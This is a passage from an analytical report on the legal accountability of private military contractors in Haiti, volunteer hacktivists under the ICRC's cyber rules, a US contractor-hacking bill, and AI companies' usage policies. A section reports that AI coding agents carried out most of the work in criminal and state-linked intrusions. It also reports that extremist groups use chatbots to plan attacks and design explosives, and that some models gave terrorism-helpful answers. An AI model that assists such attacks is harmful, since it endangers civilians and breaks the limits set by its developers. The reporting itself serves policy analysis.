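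The UN human rights office counted 60 people outside the gangs who were killed by drones and helicopters up to 15 January 2026, almost the same period that Human Rights Watch covered. Human Rights Watch's total is also 60 (43 adults and 17 children), and both organisations report 49 injured, but the UN office counts only 13 children among the dead. The matching totals suggest that the two organisations drew on much the same records. If so, the UN count adds little independent support to Human Rights Watch's.

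Each drone in Haiti probably kills far fewer people than Il Post's estimate of nearly nine. Il Post divides 1,243 deaths by about 140 attacks, and suggests that Haiti's crowded streets may explain part of the difference from Ukraine, where a drone usually kills one person. But *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) reports more than 2,000 strikes between March 2025 and October 2026. Even allowing for the extra nine months, that is far too many strikes for the 140 attacks to have used one drone each, so Il Post was evidently counting operations that could include several strikes.

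The UN Integrated Office in Haiti (BINUH) publishes its own figures every quarter. The table combines BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), its later press release *Haiti* (2026), and news summaries in HaitiLibre's *Nearly 6,000 dead and 3,000 injured by 2025 due to insecurity* and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026).

| Quarter | People outside the gangs killed or injured | Detail |
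|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | At least 32 | Includes helicopter strikes; two were girls |
| January–March 2026 | 69 | 41 killed and 28 injured; five were children |
| April–June 2026 | 9 | Six were children |
| July–September 2026 | At least 14 | 4 killed, including two children, and 10 injured |

Drone operations in the first quarter of 2026 killed or injured 69 people in total. Small Wars Journal mistakenly reports these casualties as deaths in a single strike on a gang leader's home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *El Salvador’s Troops Are Fighting Haiti’s Gangs. Who Is Protecting Civilians?* uses BINUH's figures to put civilian deaths between July 2025 and September 2026 at 87, including 21 children.

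Strikes have become less frequent recently because, according to Il Post, gangs have withdrawn from the central districts that the Task Force had attacked most. Future counts will be harder to attribute because Salvadoran troops, who arrived at the end of October 2026 after gangs abducted four of their compatriots, also fly explosive drones.

Taken at face value, BINUH's data for the first quarter of 2026 contain a point in the company's favour, because people outside the gangs made up a much smaller share of drone deaths than of deaths in ground operations. Security operations against gangs killed 1,149 people that quarter. Ground operations accounted for 626 of them, which leaves 523 for the drones. BINUH classes 41 of the 523 killed by drones as people outside the gangs, or about 8 per cent, compared with 155 of the 626 killed on the ground, or about 25 per cent.

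That comparison depends on the labels being accurate. Outsiders have few ways to check whether a man killed in a gang-controlled district was a member, a lookout or a neighbour. Gang members and relatives of the dead told Il Post that the campaign had killed hundreds of civilians. Both groups have reasons to say so, but any organisation counting deaths would find it hard to detect a false label.

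### What Prince and the two governments say

Prince mainly defends the campaign by saying that it works. He told Paton Walsh and Hu that when his company started, the gangs destroyed a police truck every week and slaughtered the occupants, and that drones and quicker air support have stopped this. He argues that killing leaders is not enough because "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". He said of the gang members that "the best place for them is in the ground".

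Haiti's government has said much less. In his first announcement, Fils-Aimé said the Task Force had "neutralised" several criminals and urged Haitians not to lose faith. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, a police spokesperson did not respond to a request for comment.

The US government says that Haiti chose to hire the contractors and is paying them. The State Department said in 2025 that it was not paying Prince or his company for any work in Haiti (WLRN, 2025). Wooster told senators that the decision was Haitian and the money was "Haitian revenue", and he justified hiring experienced fighters by describing "full-scale urban warfare" (Latin Times). He also denied that the Trump administration had ties to the contractors, which is hard to reconcile with the licence from its own State Department.

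Evidence supports part of Prince's claim. The UN said in September 2026 that security operations had helped halt the gangs' expansion in Port-au-Prince and cleared some areas. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped police take a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the capital, but he doubted that the security forces had enough people to hold the ground they took. Global Issues reports that gang members driven out of Bel Air and La Saline had gradually regained a foothold there by September.

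Prince had also aimed to reopen the road from the northern port of Cap-Haïtien to the capital within a year, but eighteen months later gangs still had checkpoints on it. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation quoted in Small Wars Journal, found in March 2026 that the drones had forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daytime attacks harder. The security forces had not killed or arrested any major leader, and leaders had responded to the drones by digging shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians, which puts those civilians at risk from further strikes.

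### Policing or war

The legality of many strikes depends on whether they count as policing or as part of an armed conflict. In policing, human rights law allows officials to kill deliberately only as a last resort, against someone who poses an imminent threat to life. In an armed conflict, IHL lets the government's forces attack a gang's fighters even when those fighters are threatening nobody at that moment.

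Prince has described the work in both policing and military terms. WMAL (2025) quotes him as saying in August 2025 that his company was providing "law-enforcement solutions". A year later he was talking about insurgencies, enemy manpower and battlefields.

Amnesty International considers the gangs a law-enforcement problem. BINUH also applies human rights law, and notes that it covers anyone acting on behalf of the state, including contractors. Human Rights Watch argues that the strikes violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. Under human rights law, the videos Human Rights Watch examined are strong evidence of a violation, because they show drones attacking vehicles and people, some of them armed, but nobody who appears to be committing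 violence or about to kill anyone. They would be much weaker evidence under IHL, because a fighter driving to his next battle is a lawful target.

The fighting has probably become intense enough to qualify as an armed conflict. More than a thousand people died in security operations in three months, Vectus has used helicopters as well as drones, and about 1.45 million Haitians had fled their homes by March 2026.

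It is less certain whether the gangs are organised enough, and the answer may differ from one gang to another. At the end of March, more than a hundred members of the Gran Grif gang, carrying rifles and portable radios, attacked 16 localities in the Artibonite region over three days and killed 95 residents. That took planning and some command. But gangs also fight one another, and these clashes killed 463 people between April and June. A court could therefore plausibly find an armed conflict with Gran Grif, or with a stable alliance of gangs, but it would struggle to treat every gang in Haiti as a single party. The US listing of the gang coalition Viv Ansanm as a terrorist organisation does not settle whether the gangs are organised enough.

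Even in an armed conflict, gang membership alone would not make someone a lawful target. IHL permits attacks on members whose continuing role is to fight, and on others only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Gangs use boys to carry messages, watch for police and collect extortion money, and UNICEF estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of gang members are minors. Listing a dead person as a gang member therefore does not establish that even IHL would have allowed the attack.

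On 20 September 2025 drones hit a birthday gathering in Simon Pelé, a neighbourhood of Cité Soleil in the capital. The reported target was an alleged gang leader surrounded by children he had offered presents to. Amnesty International counted at least 16 dead, eight of them children. Médecins Sans Frontières counted 13, including three children, and the UN human rights office reported that the blasts killed four children playing in the street nearby.

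The attack was almost certainly unlawful under human rights law, unless the man was about to kill someone. He might have been a lawful target under IHL, but the attackers still had to weigh the likely deaths of children against the military advantage and consider waiting until he left. It is hard to see how they could justify attacking then if the drone's camera showed them the party. If it did not, they had to explain why they attacked a crowded street without knowing who was there.

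Calling the campaign a war would also create risks for the company. Its contractors would themselves be lawful targets, at least while carrying out attacks. The US War Crimes Act also allows American courts to try Americans for murdering protected people in an internal armed conflict. They could not face that charge for the same killing during policing.

### What the American licence controls

US law requires Americans to get State Department authorisation before providing military services to foreigners, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey. Haiti is also under an American arms embargo, so approval there is an exception. Senators argued that armed drone operations, arms shipments and the deployment of American mercenaries "unquestionably" required licences, according to the Miami Herald. The US ambassador to Haiti has since confirmed that Vectus has a licence.

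A defence service includes training foreign forces or helping them to use weapons. The licence therefore covers work that people do abroad, unlike the export controls on goods that the Houthis' suppliers evaded. An applicant normally submits an agreement that identifies the parties and describes the services. The State Department can attach conditions, and the company must keep records. The department can also suspend or revoke the licence on foreign-policy grounds without first proving a crime, so this may be the quickest way to restrain Vectus.

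Under the department's monitoring programme, Blue Lantern, US officials check selected exports before or after approval, mainly to find out whether the buyer is genuine and whether the items have gone to the authorised user. Such a check could confirm that every drone had reached the Task Force and still miss what happened in Martissant on 11 March 2026, when a drone fell into the yard of a house and seriously injured two girls aged seven and nine, one of whom lost a foot. To learn of such injuries, the department would have to make casualty reports a condition of the licence or send someone to ask about them.

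Congress has few automatic ways to learn about such a licence. The government must notify Congress before licensing defence services worth $50 million or more, but it can license a smaller contract without notice, and the law normally keeps the business details in licence applications confidential. American rules also bar US assistance to abusive police and army units, but the State Department interprets them as not covering commercial sales, so they do not apply when Haiti pays with its own revenue.

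Senators therefore had to write a letter in June 2026, published by Senator Kaine's office, requesting any correspondence between the State Department and Prince or Vectus about the work in Haiti. In July, Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, said he was stepping up oversight because the administration planned to strengthen its ties to the company, Common Dreams reported. A letter from individual members does not compel an answer. A committee could issue a subpoena, but that usually needs the majority party's support, and Prince is an ally of the president.

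US prosecutors tried the Blackwater guards under a law that covers contractors abroad whose work supports a US defence mission. Vectus works for Haiti, so that law probably does not cover its staff now, but it might if the Pentagon gave the company a role in a US defence mission.

The UN arms embargo on Haiti is another possible control. It is meant to keep weapons from the gangs and makes exceptions for Haiti's own security forces, so the legal position of the drones may depend on whether the Task Force counts as one of those forces. The operations that Vectus ran alone make it harder to argue that it does. The embargo is also relevant to attempts to supply the gangs with drones. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that gangs were making significant use of drones, but Haitian prosecutors have pursued 36 people over an alleged attempt to acquire them in the Dominican Republic, and had released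 23 of those people by spring 2026.

### Montreux, the industry code and the UN talks

Switzerland and the ICRC led the drafting of the Montreux Document, which 17 states, including the United States, endorsed in 2008. It creates no new law. One part restates the existing legal obligations of states that hire private military companies, states where the companies operate and states where they are based. The other lists more than 70 good practices for choosing, licensing and supervising the companies. The document focuses on armed conflict, but the practices are intended to be useful in other settings too.

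Under the Montreux Document, Haiti, as the client, should have considered whether to contract out lethal strikes at all, and should have written human rights obligations and means of enforcing them into the contract. The United States, in licensing the company, should have looked at its past conduct and provided for monitoring. Neither government has published enough to show whether it took these steps, and no institution can penalise a state for ignoring the document. By the spring of 2026, BINUH had received no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into deaths or injuries caused by the security forces and the company in the strikes, even those involving children.

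Private security companies have had their own code since 2010, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. Governments, companies and civil society organisations jointly run the International Code of Conduct Association in Geneva, which certifies and monitors member companies and handles complaints. The accounts of Vectus by Amnesty International and Small Wars Journal don't address whether it is a member, so its membership remains unconfirmed.

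Membership would matter because the code is unusually specific about this kind of work. Staff whom a state authorises to help enforce the law must meet the standards that apply to its police and, at a minimum, the UN's 1990 principles on the use of force and firearms. These allow intentional killing only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A member company that set out to reduce "enemy manpower" during policing would be in breach. The association's strongest sanction is expulsion, which hurts a company if its clients insist on membership. The State Department has required membership for contractors guarding its own diplomats, but a government that wants a company to carry out strikes has little reason to do the same.

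The UN adopted a treaty against mercenaries in 1989, but it fits Haiti poorly. Its main definition covers people recruited to fight in an armed conflict, and a second covers people who join a plot to overthrow a government or undermine a state's constitutional order. Foreigners whom a government hires to police its own capital probably meet neither definition, even if newspapers call them mercenaries. The United States has also not joined the treaty.

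A new agreement could fill part of that gap. In 2017 the UN Human Rights Council set up an intergovernmental working group to draft an international framework for private military and security companies. The mandate did not specify whether the framework would be binding. States that export these services have tended to prefer voluntary rules, while others want a treaty with duties to license, supervise and prosecute. A binding text would help in Haiti only if it required the licensing state to examine how its companies use force, because the client, the Haitian government, ordered the operations.

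Haiti could act sooner through its own courts. It has set up specialised judicial units for mass crimes and financial crimes, with premises and assigned prosecutors, and in August 2026 BINUH urged the authorities to move quickly on the units' first investigations. Amnesty International's *Haiti* also called on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. A prosecutor investigating the drone strike in Simon Pelé would need to know this before naming a suspect. The prime minister's office, the Task Force or the company holds the contract, the flight records and the drone footage.

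## Hacker groups that promised to follow the Red Cross rules

Unlike Vectus, volunteer hackers usually have no contract, licence or chief executive whom senators can write to. But in October 2023, the two largest volunteer groups in the war between Russia and Ukraine publicly promised to obey a short list of rules based on IHL. One was the IT Army of Ukraine, which Ukraine's minister for digital affairs launched two days after the Russian invasion of February 2022. The other was KillNet, a pro-Russian group whose leader opened its Telegram channel at about the same time. Both were hacktivist groups, which hack for a political cause. They mostly used denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops responding.

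This case is the closest thing to an experiment in asking digital fighters to obey the law. Two opposing groups responded to the same Red Cross rules in the same week, and both tended to announce their attacks. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can say what they would have done without the rules.

### Eight rules and four duties

The ICRC (2023) published the rules on 4 October in a blog post by two of its advisers, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati. They restate existing law for anyone who conducts a cyber operation in an armed conflict, including armed groups. In short:

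1. Do not direct cyber attacks at civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware or other tools that spread by themselves and do indiscriminate damage.
3. Before attacking a military target, take every feasible step to spare civilians, and stop if the harm to them may be excessive.
4. Do not conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things that people need to survive, such as drinking water systems, or works that could release dangerous forces, such as dams and nuclear power stations.
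6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not encourage or help others to violate IHL.
8. Obey these rules even if the enemy does not.

The first rule covers only "attacks", a word Rodenhäuser and Vignati use for operations that could reasonably be expected to damage, disable or destroy objects, arguably including data, or to injure or kill people. Breaking into a system to read files is not an attack in this sense, so copying a bank's customer records would not break the first rule, although it would be a crime in most countries. Copying a hospital's records would break the fourth rule, which forbids any cyber operation against a hospital.

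Much of what the IT Army and KillNet did is harder to classify. A denial-of-service attack may take a bank's website offline for a few hours without damaging it, and governments disagree about whether a temporary loss of service counts as disabling it. A group that promised to follow the first rule could therefore keep flooding bank websites and sincerely believe it was complying.

The seventh rule also covers people who carry out no attacks themselves. Rodenhäuser and Vignati give the example of sharing technical details in a channel to help others attack civilian institutions. This is what a hacktivist channel's administrator ordinarily does, if the listed targets are civilian.

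The four duties apply to states. A state is legally responsible when hackers violate international law on its instructions or under its direction or control. Its officials must not encourage violations of IHL, whichever app they use. It must take feasible measures to prevent violations by hackers on its territory. It must also prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations. A state fails in this duty if its police ignore any hacking aimed at the enemy. The two advisers would rather have civilians stay out of these operations altogether, and ask states not to encourage or tolerate civilian involvement.

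### From refusal to promise

The first responses were mostly hostile. A KillNet representative asked, "Why should I listen to the Red Cross?", according to Computing's *Red Cross publishes hacktivist rules of engagement*. Anonymous Sudan, which was attacking companies and governments it considered hostile to Sudan or Islam, called the rules "not viable". The IT Army was undecided and thought the rules could put it at a disadvantage, Computer Weekly reported.

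Several pro-Ukrainian groups refused outright. The Record's *‘War has no rules’* describes how one of them, Hdr0, replaced the front page of the Russian Red Cross website with a statement that the organisation had no authority to set rules. This broke the fourth rule, which bars any cyber operation against humanitarian organisations. Sean Townsend, spokesman for the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, argued that, compared with bombing, hacking is one of the most humane ways to hit an enemy's infrastructure. His argument is reasonable for a railway carrying troops, but his examples included hospitals, which neither a bomber nor a hacker may attack while they are serving as hospitals.

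Within days, the two largest groups had changed their answers. KillNet's leader, who calls himself KillMilk, told the BBC that he "agrees to the terms and rules of the Red Cross" and called this a first step towards peace. The IT Army's spokesman promised to "make best efforts to follow the rules", even if that helped its opponents, and added that healthcare had long been off limits. BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict* reported that KillNet had 90,000 Telegram followers and the IT Army 160,000, and predicted a major reduction in attacks.

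The IT Army's promise was more weakly worded than KillMilk's but more believable. The IT Army acknowledged that following the rules could put it at a disadvantage and cited an existing limit on its attacks, whereas KillMilk had reversed his group's position within days without explaining why. Neither group told the BBC who would check targets against the rules or what would happen to a member who broke them.

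### What the two groups did next

KillNet kept its promise for a few days at most. On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government's main website went down and KillNet claimed responsibility. This was plainly not a step towards peace, though a lawyer for KillNet could argue that it was not an "attack" under the first rule. The site served the public, but a short outage probably did little harm.

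KillMilk announced his retirement that December, soon after a Russian news site published what it said was his real name, and handed the group to someone else. In May 2025 the KillNet name reappeared with a claim to have broken into a Ukrainian system for tracking drones. The system would have been a military target, but the claim is weak evidence that the group had kept its former leader's promise, because a Telegram brand can change hands without the new owner accepting anything the previous one said.

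The IT Army's record is more mixed. In late October 2023 it claimed to have disrupted internet providers in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Russian troops may have relied on those networks, which could make the networks lawful targets, but the attackers still had to weigh the effect on residents. In June 2024 the group claimed attacks on large Russian banks. In March 2025 it claimed an attack on Lovit, a provider serving apartment blocks in Moscow and St Petersburg. Residents lost internet access, some entry systems stopped working, and shops in the buildings could not take card payments. It is hard to see how Lovit was a military objective, and disabling a provider's service for days is easier to classify as an attack under humanitarian law than taking down a web page.

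So the IT Army appears to have kept treating services used by civilians as legitimate targets. It may well have kept to its limit on healthcare, but it had set that limit before the ICRC wrote its rules, so the promise would deserve little credit. A worse attack came from Anonymous Sudan, which had refused to follow the rules. In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers over the group's attacks, and said that one in February 2024 had forced a Los Angeles hospital to send emergency patients elsewhere for about eight hours.

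### Civilians who can lose their protection

Most volunteer hackers are legally civilians. In a November post, the ICRC (2025) sets out their duties when their hacking is part of a war, whether they act alone, in a group or for a technology company. They must find out what limits IHL sets, understand them and respect them, even if nobody in their chat channel has mentioned them.

Like a private military company's staff, they lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation:

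- **Harm:** the act must be likely to hurt a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy where people or objects are protected.
- **Direct causation:** the harm must follow directly from the act, or from an operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Link to the war:** the act must be meant to help one party to the conflict at another's expense.

A pro-Ukrainian volunteer who helps flood a Russian bank's website with traffic, locking customers out for an afternoon, has probably not caused enough harm to count as directly participating in hostilities. But a volunteer who breaks into the Russian army's supply system and delays an ammunition train has. Russian forces could lawfully attack that volunteer during the operation, or treat the computer used for it as a military objective.

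A volunteer who chose a military target, as the rules require, is more exposed to lawful attack than one who targeted civilians. Rodenhäuser and Vignati put a warning about this danger above the rules. They also note that a captured civilian hacker, like a captured rebel, may be prosecuted just for taking part. Someone thousands of kilometres from the front is far more likely to be arrested than hit by a missile.

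Fighters in an organised armed group don't regain their protection from attack between operations, so it matters whether a collective is organised. The IT Army had a spokesman, a target list and ready-made tools, which suggests that a small core was giving some direction. But anyone could become one of its 160,000 followers, including journalists and presumably Russian intelligence officers. The administrators could suggest a target but could not order a follower to attack it or punish one who hit a clinic. Treating every follower as a fighter would remove protection from attack from thousands of people who had only read messages.

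The core team's status depends partly on its relationship with Ukraine. Because this is a war between states, the team's members may count as part of Ukraine's forces if the team fights on Ukraine's behalf under a responsible command. A minister's public invitation to join is not enough to show that the team meets those conditions.

The invitation also doesn't settle whether Ukraine is responsible for what the group does. If officials chose a civilian target and told volunteers to hit it, Ukraine would be responsible for the attack. If they only cheered the volunteers on, they could still breach the duty not to encourage violations. Russia must take feasible measures against violations from its territory even if KillNet has no close links to the Kremlin, as the group has always maintained. A later section covers the larger question of responsibility for drones and other weapons.

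Governments have been slow to act on these duties. In a December 2025 report on civilians in cyber operations, the Geneva Academy (2025) was still urging states to address their growing involvement and take measures to ensure that hackers respect IHL.

### Volunteers, militias and states behind the names

The promises did not lead to a general decline in hacktivism. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, attributed nearly 80 per cent of the 4,875 incidents it analysed from July 2024 to June 2025 to hacktivists. Most were denial-of-service attacks, and only about 2 per cent of the hacktivist incidents disrupted a service. Counting incidents therefore makes hacktivists look far more damaging than they are. The attacks that do disrupt services can be serious, and governments say a state was behind the group in several of them.

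| Name | A recorded effect | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian Cyber Partisans, with a group called Silent Crow | Dozens of cancelled Aeroflot flights in Russia, July 2025 | Opponents of the Belarusian government |
| NoName057(16) | Repeated outages of government, bank and transport websites in Europe | Pro-Russian volunteers; US prosecutors say the Russian state sanctioned the project |
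| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | An overflowing water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors |
| CyberAv3ngers | Interference with control equipment at US water utilities, from November 2023 | Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to the United States |
| Predatory Sparrow | Petrol stations across Iran out of service, December 2023 | Unconfirmed; Iran blames Israel |
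| OilAlpha | Attempts to steal aid workers' login details in Yemen, reported in 2024 | Probably supporters of the Houthis |

Only the first row looks like an independent movement, though outsiders cannot rule out government help even there. NoName057(16) fits more than one category. Thousands of volunteers lent their computers to its attacks, some for small payments, while people with official backing allegedly ran the project. In July 2025 police from several countries took down more than a hundred of its servers, but the group soon resumed its attacks.

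OilAlpha is the clearest militia-linked case. The security company Recorded Future judged that the group likely supports the Houthis and found that it was targeting staff of humanitarian organisations in Yemen. The fourth rule forbids stealing a password from an aid organisation, even though the theft is not an "attack".

Predatory Sparrow also claimed compliance, saying after the petrol-station attack that it had acted in a controlled way, warned emergency services beforehand and limited the possible damage. But petrol stations mostly serve civilians, and a warning does not make them lawful targets, just as the Houthis' notices did not make merchant ships lawful targets.

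### AI in hacking: mostly states and criminals

None of the outages claimed by KillNet or the IT Army required AI. The best evidence of AI in cyber operations comes from AI companies whose models have been misused, and their most detailed cases involve states and criminals.

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same agent against about thirty targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work in that second operation, with people stepping in for a few decisions. It banned the accounts in both cases. In both operations the agent did much more than give advice, but neither involved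 a volunteer movement or an armed group.

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment. It found that the answers gave the group little it could not have got from public sources. The United States regards CyberAv3ngers as an arm of the Iranian state. The security company Check Point studied FunkSec, a group that combined political slogans with extortion and claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024. Its members seemed inexperienced and had apparently used AI to help write their malware. Some of the data they published came from earlier leaks, so the claimed total probably overstates how much AI helped them.

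Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected in May 2025 that AI-enabled tools would spread to a wider range of state and non-state groups by 2027. That is plausible, because the criminal in Anthropic's August case apparently used AI to do work that would once have needed a team, and a politically motivated amateur could do the same. AI companies see only what happens on their own services, so their reports would not cover a group that runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers.

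The reports also describe models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Independent hacktivists may therefore be able to do more now than their absence from the best-documented cases suggests. If more capable attacks do come, the ICRC's third rule will be harder to follow. It requires hackers to research an operation's effects and to stop if they do not understand what might happen, which is difficult for someone who has left most of the work to an AI agent.

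### Company hackers in the US defence bill

Private firms may soon do some of this work with a government's permission. In the United States, contractors supply tools to military hackers, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026) explains that only uniformed personnel may do the "hands-on-keyboard" part. A clause in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would change that.

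Section 1604 of US *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would let the defence secretary hire companies to break into foreign systems and keep that access open, using their own equipment. They would work under the authority of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. A government employee or member of the armed forces would have to oversee the work directly, with cleared government personnel present at all times. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress about each contract within ten days, and about the start and end of each operation within 48 hours. The pilot programme would finish by the end of 2030.

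The proposal would bar the companies from using the access to disrupt or destroy anything. It is therefore much narrower than "hack-back" plans, which would let firms pursue whoever had robbed them, or modern versions of letters of marque, the licences governments once gave to privateers. It is also stricter on paper than Haiti's arrangement with Vectus, which has run some operations alone.

Supporters of contractor cyber operations want the extra people because gaining access to a target can take months or years, and some experts believe China has ten times as many cyber personnel as the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026). Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, hopes contractors will eventually carry out disruptive operations too.

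Critics worry about how the other side will see this access. Herbert Lin of Stanford University compares it to digging a tunnel under a border without sending troops through. Kurt Sanger, a former Cyber Command lawyer, thinks it is closer to a minor trespass. Outside an armed conflict, IHL does not apply, and their disagreement is about sovereignty and escalation. Once a war has begun, a contractor who opens the way for a specific attack may be taking a direct part in hostilities, even though gaining access is not itself an attack. Gary Brown, another former Cyber Command lawyer, warned that companies working from their own equipment could become legitimate military targets. The bill reduces that risk a little by requiring companies to work in government facilities "when feasible".

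The United States would be responsible for the work of a company it hired, because Cyber Command would direct that work. The UN Working Group on mercenaries reached the same conclusion about private cyber services in 2021. The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that welcomed the group's report, wants government contracts to separate offensive from defensive services, and wants that information made public. Section 1604 provides for notices to congressional committees but not to the public.

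The proposal's future depends on a dispute over the war in Iran, which has little to do with hacking. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill, which includes the pilot, by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June 2026, MeriTalk reported. Democrats blocked the bill on the Senate floor in July over the war. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). By 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government. POGO expected that the Senate might bring the committee's version to those talks without debating it on the floor. If so, the pilot could become law without a separate vote by the full Senate on whether companies should hack for the military.

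## The terms of AI, drone and satellite companies, and whom they can stop

Islamic State and al-Qaeda have made no promise like the hackers', and both reject IHL as man-made law. Their members still accept platform terms whenever they open a chatbot account. These terms are the conditions on which a company lets customers use its model, drone, network or service. Nobody expects these users to comply, so the terms can stop them only if the company notices what they are doing and can still cut them off.

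### What extremists do with chatbots

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the group's factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, usually known as JAS. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026.

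Both factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). They asked for help with planning attacks, fixing weapons, designing explosive devices, logistics and keeping operations secret. Leaders restricted access and set up dedicated teams. One former ISWAP member described foreign trainers who gathered "the top people in a room" and used a projector to demonstrate a chatbot (eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). Another, a former commander, recalled asking AI how to jump over trenches on motorcycles (The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*).

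These accounts are the memories of 27 former members, too few to show how often the groups use chatbots or what difference it makes. A fighter may credit a chatbot with something he learned from a trainer. But members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, and people are less likely to misremember whether a group had dedicated teams than how useful one answer was. It is therefore well supported that the groups use chatbots for operations, but the claim that chatbots have made their attacks deadlier is still mostly the fighters' own opinion. Juelich describes the use as "conventional", though some interviewees said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

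Evidence from Europe and North America comes mainly from arrests. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research organisation in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in these regions since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, though it later refers to twelve. One suspect was a teenager in Montreal whom police arrested in late August 2026 over an alleged plan to attack a school. Police search suspects' phones after arresting them, so the count misses anyone they haven't caught. It also includes people who may have had no contact with any organisation.

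Propaganda is the most visible use of AI. ICCT cites research showing that jihadist and far-right networks widely use AI to produce and spread it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes younger jihadist supporters making AI-generated material without central direction. Translation is much harder to measure, because it is rarely possible to tell from a translated text which tool produced it. Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* lists translation alongside propaganda and attack planning, and contrasts Islamic State, which wants immediate results from AI, with al-Qaeda, which is taking a longer view.

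Tech Against Terrorism, described as an online watchdog with UN support in *AI Chatbots Emerge As New Terror Planning Tools For Al-Qaeda* (Prior, 2026), tested 27 models with terrorism-related prompts. About a third of the models gave answers that it judged helpful to terrorists, ICCT reports. The test measures how easily a user could get help, but not how many users have done so.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) forecasts that AI will lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning but won't transform terrorism overnight. The Nigerian evidence fits this forecast, though the groups seem to have moved faster than most observers expected.

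### Five sets of terms

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that an AI company usually puts its restrictions in an acceptable use policy, which lists the content that users may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, govern services that run on computers the company controls. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is attached to an open-weight model, which users run themselves. The same is true of the licence for V4, the model that DeepSeek (2026), a leading Chinese developer, released in April.

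| Terms | Acts they forbid | Users or purposes they single out | Exceptions for governments | A militia with lawful aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Violence and terrorism; developing, buying or using any weapon; breaking into others' systems | National security, policing and intelligence need approval | Case by case, for approved partners | May not use it for weapons or violence |
| Anthropic | Violence; designing weapons; arming drones; targeting; battlefield management | No material support for organisations associated with terrorism or violent extremism | By contract, for certain government customers | May not use it for weapons or violence |
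| Google | Facilitating violence, terrorism or illegal activity; no separate rule on weapons | None | None specific to governments; Google may allow uses with substantial public benefit | May not use it for violence; other military work is unclear |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Violence; guns and illegal weapons | Any military or warfare use | Case by case, on request | May not use it for fighting at all |
| DeepSeek, V4 weights | None | None | None needed | The licence leaves it free |

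The American companies' rules mostly forbid acts rather than kinds of user, whether or not IHL would allow those acts. The rebel unit that wants to destroy an army fuel lorry would break the terms by asking ChatGPT or Claude to help plan the attack, even if it intended to wait until the market was empty. It would break the same terms by asking for help with bombing the traders. But if it asked for a translation of Common Article 3 to read to its recruits, it would commit none of the forbidden acts. Anthropic similarly says that its policy does not categorically exclude any industry.

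The exceptions distinguish between army officers and rebels in a way that IHL does not, because governments can negotiate permission for their officers and rebels have no one to negotiate for them. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI limits each exception to a particular partner, use and set of conditions, and approved partners must still preserve human judgement over the use of force.

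Myanmar's National Unity Government claims to be the lawful government, but Anthropic's policy does not settle who counts as a governmental customer, so Anthropic would have to decide whether it qualifies. A contractor such as Vectus Global could not rely on its client's status with OpenAI, because an exception covers only the partner OpenAI has approved.

Google's policy is the least specific. It doesn't specifically ban weapons work, so to refuse a request for help with a bomb, Google would have to rely on its bans on facilitating violence or illegal activity. A militia that asked for help repairing a surveillance drone could argue that it was doing neither. The policy's broad exception for public benefit also gives Google more discretion than the other companies' written terms give them.

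### The disappearing military bans

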